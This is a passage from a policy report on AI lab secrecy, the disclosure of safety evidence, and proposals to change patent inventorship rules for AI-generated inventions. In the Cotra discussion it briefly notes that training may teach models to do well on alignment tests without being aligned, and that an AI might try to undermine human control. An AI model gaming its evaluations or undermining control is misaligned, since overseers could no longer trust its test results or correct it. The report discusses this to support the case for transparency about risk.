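None of these rules depends on who invented a method, so a lab that kept one secret because the method had no human inventor could invoke the same exceptions as a lab that never considered patenting it.

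### Advances that would be dangerous to publish

Some information could do harm in the wrong hands, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, an account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen, or an algorithm that makes AI systems much more capable. Anthropic says it cannot share all its safety information because some would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

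A patent would be a poor fit for any of these, since applying for one usually means publishing the invention. If the human-inventor rule stops a lab from applying, it removes one route to publication, which could be an accidental benefit here. But American secrecy orders depend on somebody applying for a patent, so the government would also get no warning through the patent system about an advance found by the lab's agents. Both effects are conjecture, and probably small, because a lab with a powerful new training algorithm would be unlikely to patent it anyway.

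The case for secrecy is that publishing a dangerous advance is hard to reverse and helps careless developers as much as careful ones. McCandlish draws on this idea to defend the redactions, since details that speed up other labs would also speed up the race between them. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. An outsider cannot tell from a redacted passage whether the company removed dangerous information or a competitive advantage, and often it will have removed both. A person with knowledge of past dealings similarly told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what someone needs to know to judge a model's risk.

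The debate about secrecy is much older in computer security than in AI. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the design. Claude Shannon later restated this as a maxim that one should assume the enemy knows the system. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces how this became the consensus in computer security and discusses what AI developers could learn from it.

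Security researchers concede that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it. An attacker can still find a hidden flaw, while the secrecy gives the owner a false sense of safety and keeps away people who would have reported the flaw. Publishing a flaw also teaches other designers to avoid it. Researchers therefore usually tell the developer first, wait for a fix and then publish, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Papers describing attacks were once controversial and are now a normal part of the field.

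This works well for safeguards. A researcher who finds a way around a model's refusals can tell the lab, give it time to respond and publish afterward. If a safeguard works only while nobody knows how it works, the lab should want to find that out early. But as Hall and colleagues point out, drawing on the security expert Bruce Schneier, openness improves security only if people study what is published and developers fix the bugs promptly.

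The analogy is much weaker for an algorithm that makes models more capable. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix exists and that the delay gives the developer time to install it, but no patch can undo the spread of a better training method. Kerckhoffs was also writing about defenses, which should still work when their design is public. His principle gives no reason to publish such an algorithm. A lab could reasonably publish how its safeguards work while keeping the algorithm secret.

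Disclosing evidence about risk is more like disclosing safeguards than disclosing an algorithm. Telling the public that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before does not show anyone how to achieve that rate. The underlying measurements might, so the hardest disputes are over the supporting evidence rather than the conclusions.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure need not be all or nothing. They write mostly about systems that make decisions about people, such as those that screen job applicants, but their approach also applies to AI safety. Different audiences need different information, so a regulator might see the full evidence, an evaluator most of it and the public a summary. Cofone and Strandburg would use signs that are safe to publish, such as a system's pattern of errors, to trigger further disclosure. The company would then have to justify whatever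 it still withheld.

Frontier AI lacks a good trigger of that kind. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. In Cotra's view, talk of auditing and verifying is premature because companies do not yet make standardized claims that an auditor could check.

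Cotra's argument undermines the hope that a trusted evaluator can replace public evidence. A financial auditor can keep a client's books private because accountants broadly agree on how to read them, but METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted. When experts who have seen the data disagree about what it means, other scientists need to see enough of it to test the experts' interpretations.

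## Proposals to change the inventorship rule

Changing the human-inventor rule would affect what a lab can patent and therefore what it gains from secrecy, though it would not make the lab publish its test results. Most proposals would give someone a right to AI-generated inventions. Each has to improve on current practice, in which a company can usually name a chemist as the inventor and get a patent that may later fail in court.

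### Naming the AI system as the inventor

Ryan Abbott, the law professor who argued Thaler's case in Britain, wants patent law to recognise AI systems as inventors and give the patents to the systems' owners. Courts refused to read existing statutes that way, but legislators could amend them. The lab's application would then name its agents as inventors, without having to falsely credit a chemist with conceiving the compound.

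It is hard to decide who the owner is, a problem the Australian appeal judges raised when they listed the candidates. The question matters most when a customer rents the model. If a battery maker finds an electrolyte with OpenAI's model, a rule that favors the model's owner gives the patent to OpenAI. OpenAI's standard contract would pass the patent on to the customer, but OpenAI could change its terms. Under such a rule, an AI lab that wanted a share of a drug's sales could bargain from a much stronger position.

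Legislators could avoid this by giving the patent to whoever ran the search, as Sprankling proposes for trade secrets that customers find with a public system. They would still have to decide whether such patents are beneficial. In Thaler's Japanese case, the Intellectual Property High Court doubted that simply extending the existing patent system to AI inventions would immediately encourage invention and help industry.

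### Letting owners file without naming an inventor

Two lawyers at Sterne Kessler proposed in August 2026 that Congress stop requiring applicants to identify an inventor at all. They would make three changes to the American statute:

1. Replace "individual" in the definition of an inventor with "inventive entity", which could be a person or an AI system.
2. Repeal the section that makes applicants name the inventor and makes the inventor swear an oath.
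3. Let any "legal or equitable owner" of an invention apply, whether or not a human inventor transferred the rights.

The lawyers want to remove the risk that a patent names the wrong inventors and cannot be corrected because the missing contributor is a machine. One of their examples is DN1, an antibiotic that kills the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. An AI system generated nearly 30 million candidate structures, and the researchers made and tested 22 of them. The researchers set the problem and the criteria but did not know DN1's structure until the system produced it. The lawyers do not say who invented DN1, since they lack the laboratory records and the researchers' testimony.

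They considered a simpler fix, which would bar courts from cancelling a patent because an AI system had conceived part of the invention. They rejected it because people who had contributed nothing might be tempted to exaggerate their role.

The main weakness of the lawyers' own proposal is that it assumes an AI-generated invention already has an owner. The U.S. Supreme Court held in the Stanford case that rights in an invention generally trace back to its inventor. The amendment would let an owner apply for a patent, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes to own an invention that no person conceived. The lawyers expect ownership to remain identifiable, which is plausible when a lab runs its own agents. But if a customer finds a compound using a model rented from a lab, both could claim it unless their contract settles who owns it.

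Allowing non-human inventors also raises a constitutional question. The American constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "inventors", and James Madison, defending that power in 1788, wrote of the claims of "individuals". A district court relied on Madison's words in Thaler's copyright case, but the appeals court decided the case on the copyright statute alone. The lawyers conclude that Congress is free to allow non-human inventors, but no court has tested a patent law that does so.

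Repealing the oath would also remove a restraint on mass filing, since nobody would have to swear to having conceived thousands of inventions a year.

### Counting direction as invention

Congress could keep requiring a human inventor but lower the standard for being one. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that the law might extend conception to researchers who define the problem and its constraints, give feedback and steer AI agents toward a discovery. They present this as one option and do not argue for it over the others. A chemist who limited the search to one family of compounds and corrected the agents along the way could then be the inventor of any compound the agents found, even one the chemist had never imagined.

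This would overturn the American principle that setting a goal is not inventing. It would also favor companies with the most computing power, since one employee could steer thousands of searches. Tomašev and colleagues, who work for one such company, warn that any reform must keep "compute-rich entities" from gaining too much influence over the scientific market.

A threshold for human contribution could limit the problem. The German ruling on DABUS requires a significant influence on the overall success but leaves open how much is enough. Shchetynin and colleagues cite Kim's criticism that the German approach accepts any human as an inventor and turns inventorship into a legal fiction.

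A steering test would at least suit the available evidence. Prompt logs are poor proof of conception, but they show what the person told the agents to do. A court would ask only whether those directions made a real difference, so it could avoid having to trace an idea to the person or the machine, a problem Mukherjee and Chang raise.

Shchetynin and colleagues propose using rulings on test cases to find out how much human involvement different countries require for a patent. A group of companies, universities, public bodies and individuals would create inventions with different levels of human and AI involvement, choose the most patentable one at each level, and file applications in several countries.

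Most patent offices accept the inventor's name without checking it, so many test applications could succeed without producing a ruling. Shchetynin and colleagues want examiners to share the job of resolving inventorship with judges, which would require changes to examination. Test cases can also be slow, as with Thaler's first British case, which took five years.

### Leaving AI-generated inventions free to all

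Under the current rule, an AI-generated invention that becomes public should already be free for everyone to use. Most countries would need no new law to keep it that way.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues say this works best for inventions that companies can put into products without further investment. Competing companies would adopt such an invention immediately, and customers would get the whole benefit. An electrolyte that needs $200m of testing does not fall into this category.

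Governments could pay for that kind of development. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adapting advance market commitments, in which governments or charities guarantee a minimum price for a product that does not yet exist. They have done this for vaccines for poorer countries. The successful developer earns a reward without an exclusive right. But the buyer has to know in advance what it wants, which is easier for a malaria vaccine than for a battery material nobody has thought of.

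The rule is also hard to enforce, so the public would mainly gain inventions from applicants who are honest or whose secrets leak. Strict enforcement would help with compounds that rivals can analyse, but would give labs another reason to hide manufacturing and training methods.

### A shorter or narrower right

Some legal scholars have proposed a separate, or *sui generis*, right for AI-generated inventions. It could expire sooner than a patent or cover less. They reason that an invention that costs less to find needs a smaller reward.

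The electrolyte example illustrates the appeal of the special right. Suppose this right made the company the only seller for five years, while a patent would do so for ten, and competitors needed two years to copy the electrolyte.

| Development cost | No right | Five-year right | Ten-year patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | $101m loss | $49m gain | $299m gain |
| $20m | $79m gain | $229m gain | $479m gain |

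At the higher development cost, the five-year right is enough to get the electrolyte developed. At the lower cost, the company needs no right at all, and the five-year right cuts its windfall from $400m to $150m. The five years would have to start at the first sale. If they started at filing, and testing took three years, only two years of the right would remain, which is no longer than rivals need to copy the compound.

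De Rassenfosse and colleagues accept that treating AI-generated inventions differently might be best in theory, but they oppose it in practice because they expect applicants to disguise these inventions as human ones. In the example, the company would expect to earn $250m more by naming a chemist and getting an ordinary patent. Even if a court might cancel the patent after two years, the company would still expect to earn more this way as long as the patent had more than a 37.5% chance of surviving.

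There is evidence that applicants behave this way. In 2000 the USPTO introduced an extra review, known as a "second pair of eyes", for applications on business methods, such as new ways of selling goods online. A 2006 study by Allison and Hunter, cited by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, found that applicants began writing their applications to avoid the review.

An AI-generated invention would be easier to disguise than a business method. An examiner could read a business-method application and judge what it was about, but WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026) explains that an application for a new compound need not disclose the AI system that created it, because nobody needs the system to make or use the compound.

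The business-method evidence shows that applicants respond to less favorable treatment, but not how many would disguise AI-generated inventions. Losing half of a patent's term is a much larger penalty than an extra review, so applicants would have a stronger motive to avoid it. De Rassenfosse and colleagues say that nobody can know what share of AI-generated inventions would escape detection.

Critics of a separate right for AI-generated inventions also argue that lobbyists could shape it to suit their clients and that other industries would ask for special treatment. A company choosing between pharmacologists and an AI system to develop a vaccine might pick the less efficient option because it would earn the stronger right. Legislators would also have to get around TRIPS, the treaty that guarantees patents a 20-year term, perhaps by creating a right that is not a patent, as the European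 Union did for databases.

Applicants would have less reason to hide an AI's role if they gained something by disclosing it. The certification scheme that de Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest would offer them a quicker patent in return for accepting the weaker right. But the scheme works only if ordinary patents are also open to AI-generated inventions, so legislators would first have to abandon the human-inventor rule.

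De Rassenfosse and colleagues also mention raising application fees as a company's portfolio grows. Higher fees would discourage bulk filing regardless of who or what made the invention, so an applicant would gain nothing by naming a chemist as the inventor.

### Making applicants disclose AI use

De Rassenfosse and colleagues recommend that applicants disclose whether AI was involved in an invention. To document AI involvement, Tomašev and colleagues describe a system that would record each step of a research project, including what people and AI agents contributed, in a log that nobody could secretly alter.

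Under the current rule, an applicant who admits that AI agents found a compound may lose the patent. Some applicants would therefore understate the AI's role, and others would not file. Boot and Vladimirov found that some companies turned to secrecy after the 1999 American law on publishing patent applications, which is a partial precedent. A tamper-proof log would not ensure honest disclosure, since a company running its own agents could choose which sessions to record.

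Applicants would disclose an AI system's role more reliably if doing so did not threaten the patent. If owners could file without naming an inventor, they would risk little by admitting that an AI system had done the work, and researchers could measure how common such inventions are. Combining disclosure with a shorter patent term would make disclosure less reliable, since applicants who were honest would get less protection.

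### The proposals compared

The table compares each proposal with current practice. "Evidence" marks entries supported by data on similar behavior elsewhere, and "inference" marks entries that follow from the law or from economic reasoning. "Speed" is how hard labs race to make discoveries they could patent.

| Proposal | Secrecy | Speed | Concentration | Publication of safety-relevant information |
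|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as inventor, owner takes the patent | Less for compounds (inference) | Slightly faster (inference) | More bulk filing (evidence); more power for owners of models (inference) | Little change (inference) |
| Owner files without an inventor | Less for compounds (inference) | Slightly faster (inference) | More bulk filing (evidence) | Little change (inference) |
| Direction counts as invention | Slightly less (inference) | Slightly faster (inference) | Favors companies with more computing power (inference) | Little change (inference) |
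| Free to all, strictly enforced | More for hidden methods (inference) | Slower for drugs and materials (inference) | Favors established manufacturers (inference) | Slightly less for valuable safety methods (inference) |
| Shorter or narrower right | Little change (inference) | Slower only if applicants use it; many would avoid it (evidence) | Smaller portfolios only if applicants use it; many would avoid it (evidence) | Little change (inference) |
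| Compulsory disclosure of AI use | Slightly more (evidence) | Little change (inference) | Little change, but easier to measure (inference) | Little change (inference) |

The evidence on bulk filing comes from the surge in gene-fragment patent applications in the 1990s, and it does not show that a few companies would end up owning most AI-generated inventions.

The last column hardly varies because test results and incident reports are not inventions, and patents on training methods are hard to enforce. Requiring labs to publish risk evidence would do far more for safety than any of these reforms.

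### What governments are considering

Legislators are paying little attention to inventorship. In a speech on 6 November, just after the US midterm elections, former acting USPTO head Stewart (2026, *IP at a Crossroads*) named three patent questions on which Congress could set lasting rules: what kinds of invention are eligible for patents, how challengers can attack patents, and what remedies owners can get. Inventorship was not among them. Eligibility could matter to labs because it affects whether they can patent training methods at all.

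Stewart also distinguished patent rules that change with each administration from more durable ones made by Congress. The USPTO's guidance on AI-assisted inventions is of the first kind, and the agency has already replaced it once.

Britain has decided against reform. The UKIPO consulted the public on protecting inventions devised by AI and received 48 responses, according to Shchetynin and colleagues. It concluded that existing law was sufficient for AI-assisted inventions and said it would pursue international discussions.

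Japan is the most active of the countries discussed here. Its government invited comments until 7 January 2026 on its next intellectual property program, and LexBlog lists patent inventorship among the topics. The Japan Patent Office study on inventions made with AI included interviews with 11 companies and similar organisations and five experts. Most interviewees thought that if someone patented an invention that an AI system had made autonomously, another company already using the invention should be able to continue. Some saw problems with interpreting current law this way, probably because it gives the right to continue to people who made the invention themselves or learned it from someone who did.

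This would be a modest reform with mixed effects. A lab that kept its AI-generated electrolyte secret would have less to fear from a rival's patent, which would reduce the pressure to race but give labs more reason to keep their discoveries secret. The Japan Patent Office's main patent policy panel will take up AI-related patent rules again, according to MLex's *Japan patent panel to revisit AI, cross-border invention rules*.

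The five largest patent offices, which receive about 85% of the world's applications, are working on the narrower problem of how to examine applications. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) reports that they agreed to review their joint plan on AI, first endorsed in 2021, to make examination better and more efficient. That could help them handle a surge in applications, but it would not change who counts as an inventor.

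WIPO's committee on patent law had an updated survey of AI inventorship before it when it met from 2 to 6 November 2026. The survey covers decisions on Thaler's applications in 16 countries and at the EPO. WIPO's staff wrote that the survey concentrates on how current law treats AI inventions, and that deciding what the rules should be requires policy choices.

The advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International observed in *WIPO General Assembly 2025* (2025) that WIPO's patent committee has focused on sharing information, while its copyright counterpart has struggled to agree on new norms. The patent committee's long-standing topics, listed in WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on the Law of Patents (SCP)* (2026), include patent quality, patents and health, and exceptions to patent rights. The committee is therefore unlikely to produce a treaty on AI inventorship soon.

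### What the labs have asked for

OpenAI did not ask for any change to patent law when it advised the White House on how AI could speed up American science. In its letter, *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (Park, 2025), the company asked for more computing power and electricity, open government data, training for workers, and access to advanced models for researchers. It also proposed institutes where company and university researchers would work together and agree to share their results openly.

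The letter is limited evidence of what OpenAI wants, because it went to the White House science office, which does not write patent law. But it suggests that inventorship was not among the company's main concerns about scientific discovery. The closest thing to a proposal from a lab is the paper by Tomašev and colleagues, which is academic research and does not state Google's policy.
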